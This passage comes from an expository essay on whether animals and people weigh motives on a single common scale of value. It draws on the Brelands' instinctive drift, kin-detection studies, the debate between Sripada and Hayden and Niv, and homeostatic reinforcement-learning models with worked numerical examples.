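A raccoon easily learned to pick up a single coin. When it had to put two coins in a box, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box, as raccoons do with crayfish, although it never got food for doing so. Chickens had to peck plastic capsules off a slide, but at least a fifth of them began to drag the capsules into the cage and pound them on the floor, much as a chicken breaks open a seed pod or kills a grub. The Brelands called this *instinctive drift*. After enough training, an animal shifts from what it has learned towards its species' natural way of getting food, even when this means getting food later or not at all.

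These are trainers' reports without comparison groups, and the Brelands say they chose their examples more or less at random from a large number of failures. But the failures recurred across animals and species, and each time the intruding behaviour came from that species' way of feeding. Marian Breland recalled, in CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, that behaviour analysts, and at first Skinner too, thought the couple had abandoned the field.

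Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) offered an explanation that keeps more of learning theory. They thought the drift looked like Pavlovian learning, in which an animal comes to treat a signal for food somewhat as it treats food. A coin regularly followed by a meal becomes such a signal, and a pig roots at it. That would explain why the habit took weeks to appear and why hunger strengthened it. It would also mean that the pig learned normally and that its inborn feeding behaviour determined which behaviour the learning produced.

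### Why one scale can survive these findings

Both findings count against the idea that reinforcers are interchangeable. Garcia's rats learned to associate a given punishment with one cue but not the other. The Brelands used food to strengthen coin-carrying for a few weeks, but rooting then replaced it even though the food was the same.

Neither finding rules out a common scale at the moment of choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that illness and shock both count as −10 and that a rat starts out valuing both the taste and the light at 0. Because of an inborn bias, the rat moves its value for the taste halfway to −10 after illness, and its value for the light halfway to −10 after shock, leaving the other value unchanged each time. One bout of illness therefore lowers the taste to −5 and leaves the light at 0. If thirst makes drinking worth 4, flavoured water comes to −1 and the rat refuses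 it, while plain water with the light and noise comes to 4 and the rat drinks. This rat behaves like Garcia's but still chooses by comparing single numbers.

The rat could not *learn* from a single number alone, though. It can't tell from a reward of −10 whether to blame the taste or the light, so it also has to register what kind of bad event occurred. Standard reinforcement learning allows this, because an agent observes its state as well as its reward, and nausea could be part of the state. A single reward can therefore still work, but only if the animal has inborn assumptions about what causes what.

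The pig is harder to fit into a single-reward formula. An observer can add a value for anything an animal does, so the explanation that the pig valued rooting for its own sake, and more than the lost food, would be an outside description that no behaviour could contradict. It would mean more if someone measured how much food a pig gives up for a chance to root, and then used that figure to predict what it does in a new situation. The Brelands varied the pig's hunger but not how much food it lost by rooting, and hunger probably made both the food and the coin more attractive.

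### From a mother's care to an estimate of kinship

Cosmides and Tooby (2013) expect each specialised system in people to have its own variables, cues and rules. In *Internal Regulatory Variables and the Design of Human Motivation*, Tooby, Cosmides and colleagues propose that the brain stores many magnitudes, which they call *internal regulatory variables*, used only as inputs to such systems. The body has many simple examples, such as the level of oxygen in the blood. When the kidneys detect that it is too low, they release a hormone that increases the production of red blood cells, and the person feels nothing. A forager deciding whether to gather mongongo nuts needs at least four magnitudes for each food: its calories per gram, the size it comes in, and the time it takes to find and to prepare. Models that use all four predict what foragers look for better than models that use calories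 alone.

Tooby and colleagues expect the same for social life. They think the brain keeps estimates of how dangerous a particular person would be in a fight, how valuable they would be as a sexual partner, and how closely related they are. The last of these, which they call the *kinship index*, has the most detailed evidence.

Nobody can see genetic relatedness, so the brain has to infer it from cues. It can't find out by experience which cues are reliable, because it would have to know already who its relatives were in order to check. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, therefore suppose that selection built in the cues, and they propose two for recognising brothers and sisters:

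- **Seeing one's mother care for a newborn.** Among our ancestors, a baby that one's mother nursed was very probably her own. But only an older child can use this cue, since a younger one was not yet born when the older sibling was a baby.
- **Years of living together.** Parents keep their children close until late adolescence, so siblings spend more of childhood together than other children do.

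A proposed mechanism called the *kinship estimator* combines these cues into a single index for each familiar person. If someone saw their own mother care for that person as a baby, the index is high straight away, and years of living together make little or no further difference. Otherwise, the index rises slowly with each year they live together.

Two separate systems then use the index. The altruism system makes a person readier to help someone with a high index, and the sexual attraction system makes the thought of sex with that person disgusting. As a side effect, people who feel this disgust also judge incest between other people's siblings more harshly. A person notices only the wish to help or the disgust, not the index itself.

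The kinship index matters to the wider dispute because a high index makes a woman's brother more worth helping but less sexually desirable to her. If her brain stored one overall value for him, anything that raised it should make him more attractive in every way, so the index can't be a measure of that value.

### The evidence from brothers and sisters

Lieberman and colleagues could not assign children to families, so they compared people whose childhoods differed. More than 600 people, mostly of student age, answered questions about each of their siblings. A sample of 154 reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. Other participants rated or ranked how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling, and some ranked 19 wrongs, including consensual sex between a brother and sister, from least to most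 immoral.

The researchers then tested how well the number of years two siblings had lived together predicted each answer. They report the result as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means one quantity follows the other exactly.

| What the years together predict | Did not see mother care for the newborn | Saw mother care for the newborn |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism towards the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
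| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust at sexual contact, ranked | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust at sexual contact, rated (men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

As the model predicts, each extra year together went with somewhat more altruism and aversion among people without the stronger cue, most of them younger siblings. Among people who had that cue, the years hardly mattered. The scatter of the data suggests that 14 to 18 years together raise the index as high as seeing the mother with the baby. A correlation of 0.41 is respectable for this kind of research, but it accounts for only about 17 per cent of the differences in altruism between sibling pairs. For the men's ratings of disgust, the figure is about 6 per cent.

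Several other results are hard to explain without a kinship mechanism. Years spent living with a sibling predicted moral opposition to incest only when the sibling was of the opposite sex. If those years were only a sign of a stable or religious home, the sibling's sex should not matter. The years were also not associated with harsher judgements of robbery, drunkenness or other wrongs unrelated to incest. And they predicted altruism and sexual aversion even towards siblings whom people believed to be adopted or step-siblings.

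The evidence for the stronger cue, seeing one's mother nurse the baby, is weaker. The researchers counted the cue as present if a person had lived with the sibling since the sibling's birth and was certain that they had the same mother. They did not ask whether participants remembered the nursing itself. Among older siblings, this measure had a correlation of 0.32 with altruism, and 0.22 after the researchers allowed for years lived together. But 102 of the 128 pairs had the cue, so the result depends on the 26 pairs without it, many of them presumably from unusual families. For moral opposition to incest, the corresponding correlation of 0.31 comes from 30 people, 27 of whom had the cue, which leaves a comparison group of only three.

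Lieberman and colleagues infer a single index because altruism and aversion follow the same pattern. They argue that if the two cues fed directly into each system, their effects would add up, but in the data one cue cancels the other. This is good evidence that something combines the cues before they affect behaviour, but weaker evidence that the combining happens only once, since each system could have its own estimator with the same rule. One group of people answered about favours and kidneys and another about disgust, so the study cannot show that altruism and aversion rise together in the same person.

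Daniel Sznycer and colleagues reported in 2016 that both cues predicted altruism between siblings in samples from California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina, so the altruism half of the model is fairly secure. The sexual half draws on older studies of unrelated children who grew up together, in shared nurseries or as future spouses in the same household. Lieberman and colleagues note that these people married each other less often than expected or, if their families married them to each other, had fewer children and more divorces. However, marriage records are an indirect measure of desire. Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed adults from Israeli kibbutzim for a 2009 study and found that many remembered being attracted to children they had grown up with. A shared childhood may weaken attraction on average without producing disgust in most people.

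### Weighing another person's welfare

The kinship index has to affect decisions somehow, and for altruism Tooby and colleagues propose a second variable, the *welfare trade-off ratio*. It is the weight that one person puts on another's welfare relative to their own. With a ratio of 0 the other person doesn't count at all, and with a ratio of 1 they count as much as oneself. The rules are simple:

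take something for yourself if your benefit > ratio × the other person's cost

help someone if your cost < ratio × the other person's benefit

Suppose a man gives his brother's welfare 0.5 times the weight of his own, and a stranger's 0.1 times. He would gain 3 from eating the last of the food, and the other person would lose 8. He leaves the food for his brother, whose weighted loss of 4 is greater than his own gain, but eats it if the other person is the stranger, whose weighted loss is only 0.8. These ratios can change. Tooby and colleagues think anger evolved partly to make other people give more weight to the angry person's welfare.

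These rules only work if the man can express his own gain and his brother's loss in the same units, so one of the most specialised systems that evolutionary psychologists have proposed contains a small common currency. The brain also has to compare different motives, as with the mother and the python. Tooby and colleagues think it does this by tagging even very different feelings, such as the richness of ice cream and the effort of fetching it, with "payoff information".

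### Seven motives or fifteen

Researchers differ on how many specialised motives there are. In *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs* (2010), a revision of Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, Douglas Kenrick and colleagues listed seven: immediate physiological needs, self-protection, affiliation, status, finding a mate, keeping a mate and parenting. In *The Anatomy of Motivation* (2013), Robert Aunger and Valerie Curtis listed fifteen, which they called necessary and sufficient: lust, hunger, comfort, fear, disgust, attraction, love, nurture, creating, hoarding, affiliation, status, justice, curiosity and play.

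Much of the difference comes from how finely each list divides motives. Hunger and comfort both fall under Kenrick's physiological needs, and fear and disgust could both count as self-protection. Status and affiliation are on both lists. But curiosity, play, justice, creating and hoarding have no obvious place among Kenrick's seven, so the lists also differ in what counts as a separate motive.

Both teams worked mainly from the problems our ancestors had to solve, so Nettle and Scott-Phillips's warning about dividing the mind that way applies to both lists. Experiments like Garcia's give firmer guidance. Rats connect nausea with taste and pain with sights and sounds, and they react to the two with different movements. If people resemble rats in this respect, this is a reason to separate disgust at bad food from fear of injury, as Aunger and Curtis do.

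The same test would yield more than fifteen motives. Disgust at incest depends on childhood cues that have nothing to do with bad food, so it might deserve a separate entry. The kinship index complicates any count because one estimator controls both family loyalty and sexual aversion, which makes one mechanism or two depending on whether we count estimators or the behaviours they control.

Another approach is to look for motives in how people differ. *An evolutionary theory of human motivation* (2005) proposes a hierarchy of motives, each of which solves a particular fitness problem, and predicts that researchers can measure them as differences between individuals. If people who care a lot about status don't especially care about safety, the two motives are probably separate. But this method can't find a motive that is equally strong in everyone. When Lieberman and colleagues asked women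 how disgusting they would find kissing or having sex with a brother, the ratings averaged 11.7 out of 12. The women's answers varied so little that the researchers had to drop them from that analysis. A researcher who relied on individual differences could therefore have missed this aversion in women, even though it was strongest in them.

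## The argument that choice needs one common scale of value

However many motives an animal has, it has only one body with which to act on them. According to the physiologist Michel Cabanac's *Pleasure the common currency* (1992), the animal-behaviour researchers McFarland and Sibly concluded from this in 1975 that an animal has to rank its priorities and needs a common currency to do so. Byrnes's argument about television and the gym has the same form.

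The philosopher David Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, calls this the "final common path" argument and states its conclusion more cautiously. If many demands have to pass through one bottleneck, it is more *likely* that something in the brain represents their value on a single scale. He is right to be cautious, because a gazelle whose fear switches off its hunger can settle on an action without comparing the two on a single scale.

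### Expected future reproduction as a currency

McNamara and Houston, working from the theory of natural selection, wrote in 1986 that anyone who explains behaviour by its evolutionary advantage "has to find a 'common currency'" for its costs and benefits. Subtracting a risk of death from the benefit of a mouthful of grass, for example, requires putting both in the same units. McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality models in behavioural biology*, use *reproductive value* as the unit. This is roughly the number of offspring that an animal in a given condition can expect to leave from now on.

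Suppose, with invented numbers, that feeding in the open carries a 10 per cent risk of death. A hungry animal can expect 0.40 future offspring if it goes without the meal and 0.80 if it eats and survives. A sated animal can expect 0.90 without the meal and 0.92 with it. Dead animals leave no more offspring, so the sums are:

hungry: 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 if it feeds, 0.40 if it hides

sated: 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.828 if it feeds, 0.90 if it hides

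The hungry animal should feed and the sated one should hide. The danger costs them about the same, since each stands to lose a tenth of what it would have after the meal (0.08 for the hungry animal and 0.092 for the sated one). But the meal itself is worth 0.40 to the hungry animal and only 0.02 to the other. The same figures give the largest risk each should accept:

largest acceptable risk = 1 − (future offspring without the meal ÷ future offspring with it)

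That comes to 50 per cent for the hungry animal and about 2 per cent for the sated one. So the amount of food that makes up for a given danger depends on the animal's condition, but food and danger can still be measured on one scale, reproductive value.

McNamara and Houston's claim is about what natural selection favors. The sum may also describe an animal's behavior well, but it doesn't follow that any animal computes it.

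Even as a description of how animals choose, a single scale of value is still mostly a goal. According to Spurrett, behavioural ecologists have had most of their successes with narrower currencies, such as the rate at which an animal gains energy while foraging. They have made much less progress in explaining how animals divide their time between food, mates and safety, which would require a broader currency than energy.

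### A rule that gives the same behaviour

An animal could behave correctly in the example by following the rule "feed when reserves are low". It would need a way to sense its reserves and a threshold between the hungry animal's level and the sated one's. It would not need to estimate its risk of death, its future offspring or the benefit of a meal. Selection could set the threshold by removing animals that fed too often or too rarely.

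The rule and the sum can lead to different choices when the danger changes. If the risk rises to 60 per cent, the hungry animal can expect only 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.32 offspring from feeding, so it should hide, but under the rule it feeds. If the risk falls to 1 per cent, the sated animal can expect 0.99 × 0.92 = 0.911, so it should feed, but under the rule it hides. An experimenter can therefore tell the two apart by varying the danger as well as the animal's hunger, but not by varying hunger alone.

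Some real animals get by with such rules. Spurrett describes the giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea*, which eats almost any animal matter it meets, including other sea slugs and their eggs. It would leave few descendants if it also ate its own eggs. When it lays them, it releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving, so it avoids eating them without comparing the calories in an egg with the loss of an offspring.

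The slug's problem is easy because it should never eat the eggs it is laying, however hungry it is. In *The Descent of Preferences* (2018), Spurrett thinks an animal does better to represent the value of its options when it can do many things whose benefits and drawbacks vary. A trip to a waterhole, for example, uses energy and time, exposes the animal to predators and takes it away from a possible mate, while the benefit depends on how thirsty the animal is. A separate rule for each combination of needs and dangers would soon become unwieldy.

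But representing value has drawbacks too, and Spurrett says that no organism does it completely and consistently. An animal might have finely graded preferences among foods but switch between foraging and other activities by some cruder method. Its common scale would then cover choices among foods but not the choice between food and safety, which is what Miller and Byrnes disagree about.

### "How else?"

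The most developed recent defence of a common scale is Chandra Sripada's *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026). Sripada defines a common currency as a single continuous dimension that represents how good or bad each alternative is overall. It must show *how much* better one alternative is than another, not just rank them. He presents this as an empirical claim that may hold in some areas of psychology and fail in others.

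One of his arguments, which he calls "How else?", is that a common scale is more economical. Suppose an animal can trade off ten goods, such as food, water, warmth and rest. On one scale it needs only nine exchange rates, because it can value every other good in units of food. With a separate rule for each pair of goods, it needs 45 rules. Rolls (2023), in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, estimates that genes specify about 100 kinds of reward and punishment, from the taste of salt to the crying of an infant. That would mean 99 exchange rates or 4,950 pairwise rules. Rolls himself combines a long list of inborn motives with decisions between reward values.

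Learning makes the difference larger. If a food stops being nourishing, an animal with one scale has to lower one number, while an animal with pairwise rules for ten goods has to correct the nine rules that involve that food.

However, the count holds only if the animal makes graded trade-offs. A fixed order of priority, such as safety before water and water before food, needs no exchange rates. Its drawback is that the slightest danger would outweigh any amount of food. The question "How else?" is therefore persuasive only where animals accept more danger for more food, and how widely they do so has to be tested by experiment.

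Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that people compare options on a common scale very often. Someone choosing between an orange and a car can take the orange if they are very thirsty, or the car if they have to get somewhere, without knowing what either is worth. Hayden and Niv think many everyday choices are like this. When two options serve the same need about equally well, people may pick at random or repeat what they did last time. They also point out that shoppers can spend a long time comparing brands of tuna, although their time is worth more than the money they could save. This mistake should be easy to avoid if people valued time and money on one scale by default.

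Hayden and Niv also describe how a swarm of honeybees picks a site for a new hive. Sites differ in about 20 ways that matter to the bees, including size, sunlight and safety from predators. A scout checks only three or four of these, and does it badly. If the site seems good enough, she returns and signals its quality. Other bees join her, and support builds for competing sites until one wins. The swarm chooses one site although no bee has worked out the overall value of any site.

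This is a good example of choice without full valuation, but a poor example of choice without a common scale. Each scout turns size, sunlight and other features into a signal of quality, which affects how many bees she recruits. The bees seem to have a common scale, though a rough and incomplete one, and Sripada's definition doesn't require the scale to be accurate.

### One number for learning, none for choosing

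Hayden and Niv have a stronger counterexample from reinforcement learning, where an agent can learn what to do without storing a value for each action. In an *actor-critic* system, the critic learns to predict how much reward to expect in each situation. The actor then becomes more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than predicted, and less likely to repeat one that turns out worse.

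Suppose four levers deliver 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After long training, the actor's weights for the levers may be 0, 0, 1 and 0, so it always pulls the third lever. No other lever delivers more juice, but the weights don't show that the fourth is just as good, or that the second is better than the first. If the third lever were removed, an animal that had stored the values would go straight to the fourth, but the actor's weights wouldn't favor the fourth until it had learned more.

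Sripada answers this by distinguishing a *decision-phase* currency, which an agent uses to compare its options, from a *learning-phase* currency, which it uses only to improve its habits. He gives two arguments that the actor depends on a common currency after all, one of which is that the actor's weights carry information about value because they show which action brings the most reward. But the weights show only which action is best, and by his own definition a currency must also show how much better it is than the others.

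His other argument is better. Training adjusts the actor's weights by amounts that depend on a single running total of reward, which can include food, safety and anything else the agent is built to want. So training combines different goods into one number, even if no such number exists when the agent acts.

Hayden and Niv had already granted much of this. They accept that reinforcement learning presupposes a common currency insofar as it adds up different rewards, and deny only that the brain uses one by default when it chooses. The two sides largely agree about how an actor-critic works but disagree about what to call it. Like the creatures in Ackley and Littman's simulation, an actor-critic learns from a single signal and chooses without computing a value for each option. A gazelle built this way would fit Miller's account of choice better than Byrnes's.

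Experimenters can test whether a value signal serves learning or choice, but their results so far disagree. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* reports that value signals in this region drive only learning, while *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* links signals in the same region to choice.

### A currency for systems instead of options

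Brains seem to have several systems for choosing, and these may not produce comparable outputs. Sripada gives the example of a planning system that works out the consequences of two options and values A at 12 and B at 4. A habit system, trained like the actor, recommends B without assigning a value to either option. The two systems therefore have no common scale for comparing A and B.

Sripada suggests that the brain then chooses which system to follow. It could estimate each system's value from its past accuracy, its speed and the effort it takes. Suppose, using invented figures, that following the planner in similar situations has brought an average reward of 8, minus 3 for time and effort. Following habit has brought 6, minus 0.5. The planner's value is 5 and habit's is 5.5, so the person follows habit and takes B. Sripada calls this scale for comparing systems a *meta-level* currency,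 as opposed to an *options-level* currency for comparing the options themselves.

Some evidence suggests that people do this. In experiments by Kool, Gershman and Cushman, people planned more when more reward was at stake, but only in tasks where planning made them more accurate. If they had been following a rule to think harder whenever the stakes were high, they would also have planned more in the tasks where planning didn't improve accuracy.

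Sripada uses the same idea to answer Hayden and Niv's point that people often choose by *heuristics*, shortcuts that skip most of the calculation. For example, a person using the priority heuristic to choose a flat compares the rents first. If one flat is much cheaper, they take it. If the rents are close, they compare the next most important feature, such as the distance to work. They never combine rent and distance into an overall score. Hayden and Niv note that this heuristic reproduces many known patterns in how people choose between gambles.

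Sripada concedes that people who use a heuristic don't choose directly by the value of their options, but he argues that value still guides their earlier choice of heuristic. Lieder and Griffiths proposed in 2017 that people learn by trial and error which strategy works best for each kind of problem, weighing its accuracy against the time it takes. They tested this model against three simpler accounts of how people choose strategies, and the results favoured it.

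These studies support a common scale for comparing ways of deciding, whereas the original argument was about a common scale for comparing things like food and danger. A rating of planning or habit doesn't measure how much grass makes up for a nearer lion. A gazelle might even use such ratings to decide whether to follow its hunger or its fear, based on how well each had served it in similar places. It would then be rating both motives on one scale without ever adding hunger to fear.

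### Can a common scale give inconsistent answers?

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, deny that people have any universal scale of value. They imagine a university choosing between two candidates for a job. One scores 62 on a standard measure of research citations and 4 out of 10 for teaching. The other scores 40 for research and 7 for teaching. The selectors can compare the candidates on each measure. But in Walasek and Brown's view, the selectors have no way to tell whether 22 points of research outweigh 3 points of teaching, so they have to decide which of the two matters for this job.

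Walasek and Brown call the standard that applies in a particular case a *covering value*. People can make trade-offs within one covering value. For example, if being outgoing and being conscientious both count towards good teaching, a very outgoing candidate might make up for being slightly less conscientious. But if people switch between covering values from one choice to the next, their choices will be inconsistent. Researchers find such inconsistencies, and adding a third candidate can change how people choose between the first two.

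One could test this account by changing the candidates' scores a little at a time. Suppose the selectors prefer the stronger researcher until the other candidate's research score reaches 55. If that other candidate's teaching rating then rises from 7 to 8, selectors who use one scale should accept her at a somewhat lower research score, perhaps 52, while selectors who have decided that only research matters should still require 55.

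Sripada replies to the argument from inconsistency by distinguishing between the utility function of standard economics, an outside description of orderly preferences, and a *mechanistic* currency, which the brain computes and which causes the choice. Attention, memory and random noise can all affect the computation, so the single number the brain gives an option can change from one choice to the next. A brain that compares these numbers could therefore produce circular preferences, even though no utility function over the options themselves could represent them.

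This is a good answer to anyone who infers from inconsistent choices that the brain has no common scale. But it also makes the scale's existence harder to test, a problem Hayden and Niv anticipated. If an apple can have one value after a person eats an orange and another after they only look at one, any choice is consistent with a common scale, just as the pig's rooting is if an observer gives rooting its own value.

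### Whether the view is still testable

According to Sripada, the common currency view would be false if evidence overturned all or most of the mechanisms it relies on, including his accounts of learning, comparison, competition between systems and the selection of heuristics. This standard makes the view very hard to refute. If researchers found that people do not compare options on one scale, the view would lose its most interesting claim, but a defender could still call it true by saying that the currency works during learning or ranks systems instead.

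Sripada also offers a stricter standard that judges the view separately in each area. If people choose in some area by fixed rules or rankings alone, the view is false there. His distinctions help researchers apply this standard, as long as they say beforehand which currency they mean. Miller could accept that a single number trains an animal's habits, but he would be wrong if animals weighed food against danger on a common scale whenever they chose between them.

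It would also help to say what the common currency is. Cabanac proposes pleasure, which is easier to test than "value" because people can report it. Mountaineers, whom Spurrett mentions, pose a problem for this proposal because they willingly put up with a great deal of pain. But Cabanac measures pleasure partly by what a person or animal chooses, and to that extent no choice could be evidence against his proposal. Sripada avoids the difficulty by defining value through its role in decisions and leaving open how it relates to pleasure.

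Hayden and Niv suggest testing for a property that value should have and other quantities should lack. Neurons that encode value should respond about the same way to two pictures shown together, each promising 0.1 millilitres of juice, as to a single picture promising 0.2 millilitres. Their response should also stay the same when an experimenter increases preference for an option just by showing it more often, since the juice is worth no more than before. This second test assumes that value and preference can differ. If they never do, Hayden and Niv say, nobody can tell a neuron that encodes value from one that encodes preference.

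### The exchange-rate test

A test of behaviour can avoid this problem by using some choices to predict others. Economists' first well-known scale of subjective value does badly on such a test. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli discussed a game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 1 dollar for heads on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds half a dollar to the average prize, so the average is infinite, yet people won't pay even 10 dollars to play. Bernoulli explained this by supposing that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. Hayden and Niv object that if the value of money levels off quickly enough to fit what people will pay, it no longer predicts their other choices.

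The same kind of test can distinguish a common scale from a separate rule for each pair of motives. Suppose an animal is indifferent between 1 gram of food and 2 millilitres of water, and also between 2 millilitres of water and 10 minutes of warmth. If it compares all three on one scale, it should be indifferent between 1 gram of food and 10 minutes of warmth. If it uses a separate rule for each pair, the amount of warmth that matches 1 gram of food could just as well be 3 minutes or 40. Ten goods make 45 pairs. Nine of these are enough to fix the scale, which leaves 36 predictions to test.

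The experimenter has to match whole amounts, as in this example, instead of assuming a constant rate per gram. A second gram of food may be worth less than the first, and the animal's choices would then look inconsistent under a constant rate even if it had a perfect common scale. The animal's condition also has to stay the same. In the feeding example, the largest acceptable risk was 50 per cent for the hungry animal and 2 per cent for the sated one, so an animal that ate during the experiment would seem inconsistent when it had only become less hungry. Choices can also seem inconsistent when one good changes the value of another, as when dry food makes water more attractive.

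If an animal fails the test under these conditions, it does not have a stable common scale for those goods. Sripada could still suppose that attention shifts the values from one comparison to the next, but he would have to predict which comparisons it would distort and in which direction, as some of the models he cites are meant to do.

Passing the test is weaker evidence, because selection could have tuned many separate rules until they agreed. An animal whose rules for food, water and warmth clashed might waste effort swapping one good for another. Selection can tune rules this way only for choices that the animal's ancestors often faced, so passing is stronger evidence when the goods are unfamiliar.

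A stronger test would be to change the value of one good partway through the experiment. Suppose a rat learns, while choosing between water and a food it used to like, that the food no longer satisfies its hunger. The experimenter then has it choose between the food and warmth for the first time since the change. A rat with one scale should already accept less warmth in place of the food, because it has lowered the only value it keeps for that food. A rat with a separate rule for each pair should require as much warmth as before until it has learned about that pair too.

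## Many built-in needs feeding one learning signal

An animal could fail the exchange-rate test and still learn from a single number, because the test only measures how it chooses. According to several theories of motivation, hunger, thirst, fear and other needs are separate and built in, but the brain combines them into one learning signal that strengthens or weakens behaviour. The theories differ on how much the genome specifies and how much of what an adult cares about is learned.

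### Hunger and thirst in one formula

The most exact of these theories revives Clark Hull's idea that animals repeat whatever reduces a drive. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin describe the body as a list of variables, such as glucose level, temperature and water balance, each with its own set point. Drive is a single number for how far the whole body is from its set points. To calculate it, one raises each deviation to the power n, adds the results and takes the m-th root:

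drive = (|deviation₁|ⁿ + |deviation₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The reward for eating, drinking or anything else is the amount by which drive falls:

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose n is 4, m is 2, and an animal is 2 units short of food and 3 units short of water.

drive now: √(2⁴ + 3⁴) = √97 ≈ 9.85

after one unit of water: √(2⁴ + 2⁴) = √32 ≈ 5.66, so the reward is about 4.19

after one unit of food: √(1⁴ + 3⁴) = √82 ≈ 9.06, so the reward is about 0.79

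If the animal were equally hungry but not thirsty, the same unit of food would reduce its drive from 4 to 1 and earn a reward of 3. Thirst therefore cuts the food's reward by almost three-quarters.

This interaction comes from taking the root. If m were 1, there would be no root, and the reward for the food would be 2⁴ − 1⁴ = 15 whether or not the animal was thirsty. Because n is larger than m, food is also more rewarding to a hungrier animal. Without thirst, the reward for a unit of food is 3 when the animal is 2 units short and 5 when it is 3 units short. If n and m were equal, the reward would be 1 in both cases.

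Both effects occur in real animals. Hungrier rats make more responses for a food reward before they give up. Hunger also inhibits sexual behaviour, and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

In the example, even a meal that removed all the animal's hunger would earn only 0.85, so no amount of food could match one unit of water. If the animal were 10 units short of water, a unit of food would earn only about 0.07. The animal would still value food and water on one scale, but someone who watched it ignore food might conclude that thirst had switched off its hunger, as the sight of a lion might switch off the gazelle's. To test which explanation is right, an experimenter could offer two equally good sources of water and put food beside one of them. An animal that still valued the food at 0.07 would choose the water beside it, whereas an animal whose hunger was switched off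 would have no preference.

The formula also makes animals cautious. A hungry animal that is 2 units short of food, and not thirsty, earns a reward of 3 from a guaranteed unit of food. A gamble with an even chance of 2 units or nothing earns 4 or 0, which averages only 2. In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, agents could move between a place with steady food and one with equally plentiful but more variable food. They learned to prefer the steady one.

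Eating too much brings a penalty because it moves the body past its set point. For this animal, a third unit of food would bring a penalty of 1. Some rival models multiply meal size by hunger, so they predict that a bigger meal is always more rewarding. An experiment with very large meals could distinguish between the two kinds of model.

### Why collecting reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that collects as much of this reward as possible also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points, provided that later rewards count for less. Their proof treats time as continuous, but the reason is easier to see in steps. Call the drive at the start D₀, the drive one step later D₁, and so on. The total reward is then

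(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so it gets the most reward by minimizing the sum in the last bracket. That sum is the total of its future drives, with later ones counting for less.

If γ were 1, every drive except the first and the last would cancel out. An animal that nearly died of thirst would collect the same total reward as one that was never thirsty, as long as both started and ended in the same condition. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason animals discount future rewards. Another possible reason is that an animal may die before a late reward arrives.

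The proof answers an old complaint that theories of reward are circular, because they explain what animals seek by reward and define reward as whatever animals seek. Here reward depends on quantities that a physiologist can measure. But the proof applies to an agent that has already learned the best way to behave, and it is not evidence that brains compute drive by this formula.

The model explains some behaviour that Hull's theory could not. In one experiment, animals received a cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Their temperature fell markedly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance. An animal that responded only to its present drive would have no reason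 to do this, because its temperature is normal when the cue arrives. In the model, the animal learns from the total of present and future rewards, so it accepts a small deviation now to prevent a larger one later.

Digestion is too slow to provide a quick learning signal, so Keramati and Gutkin suppose that the brain estimates the benefit of food and water from taste and smell. They cite an experiment on thirsty animals that had learned to press a green key for water. The experimenters disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth for one group and the same amount straight to the stomach for the other. Only the first group switched to the yellow key. Yet water satisfies thirst by either route, and in related tests animals stopped drinking after the same total amount, however it was divided between mouth and stomach. So the animal learns from an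 estimate of how far a need has fallen, and that estimate can be wrong. Keramati and Gutkin explain the appeal of saccharin this way, since it tastes nourishing but contains no calories.

The model handles overeating differently, by adding a fixed bonus to the reward for very tasty food. This bonus doesn't depend on the body's needs, and it leads the simulated agents to eat past their set point. The bonus reproduces the behaviour, but the theory doesn't predict its size, and one could add a similar bonus for anything an animal likes.

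Danger is a bigger gap, because a lion doesn't move any bodily variable away from its set point until it bites. Keramati and Gutkin show that their agents learn to avoid dangerous extremes without visiting them. They started 100,000 agents 30 units from the set point and let each move one unit at a time. Over 1,500 trials, none got further than 61 units away, because every step in the wrong direction brought a small punishment. But a gazelle gets no such punishments as it walks towards a lion, so its fear needs some other built-in source.

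### What evolution would reward

If natural selection supplies the sources of reward, simulations can show which ones it would favour. *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) simulated creatures that inherited evaluation networks and at first learned to run towards carnivores. Their world gave no feedback except survival and reproduction. Populations that both learned and evolved were more likely to last until the end of the simulation than populations that did only one. Once selection had corrected the evaluation networks, a creature could learn within its lifetime from a network that changed only over generations.

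Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a search for the best reward function. Their simulated animals lived for 75,000 time steps in a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. One corner always had food and another always had water during an animal's life, but the corners differed from one life to the next. Eating removed hunger for one step. After an animal drank, its thirst had a 10 per cent chance of returning at each step. A thirsty animal could not eat.

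The researchers gave an animal one point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry, and nothing for drinking. The animals learned by Q-learning, the method in the gazelle example, from a reward that depended only on whether they were hungry and thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions and measured how much fitness each produced. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
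|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

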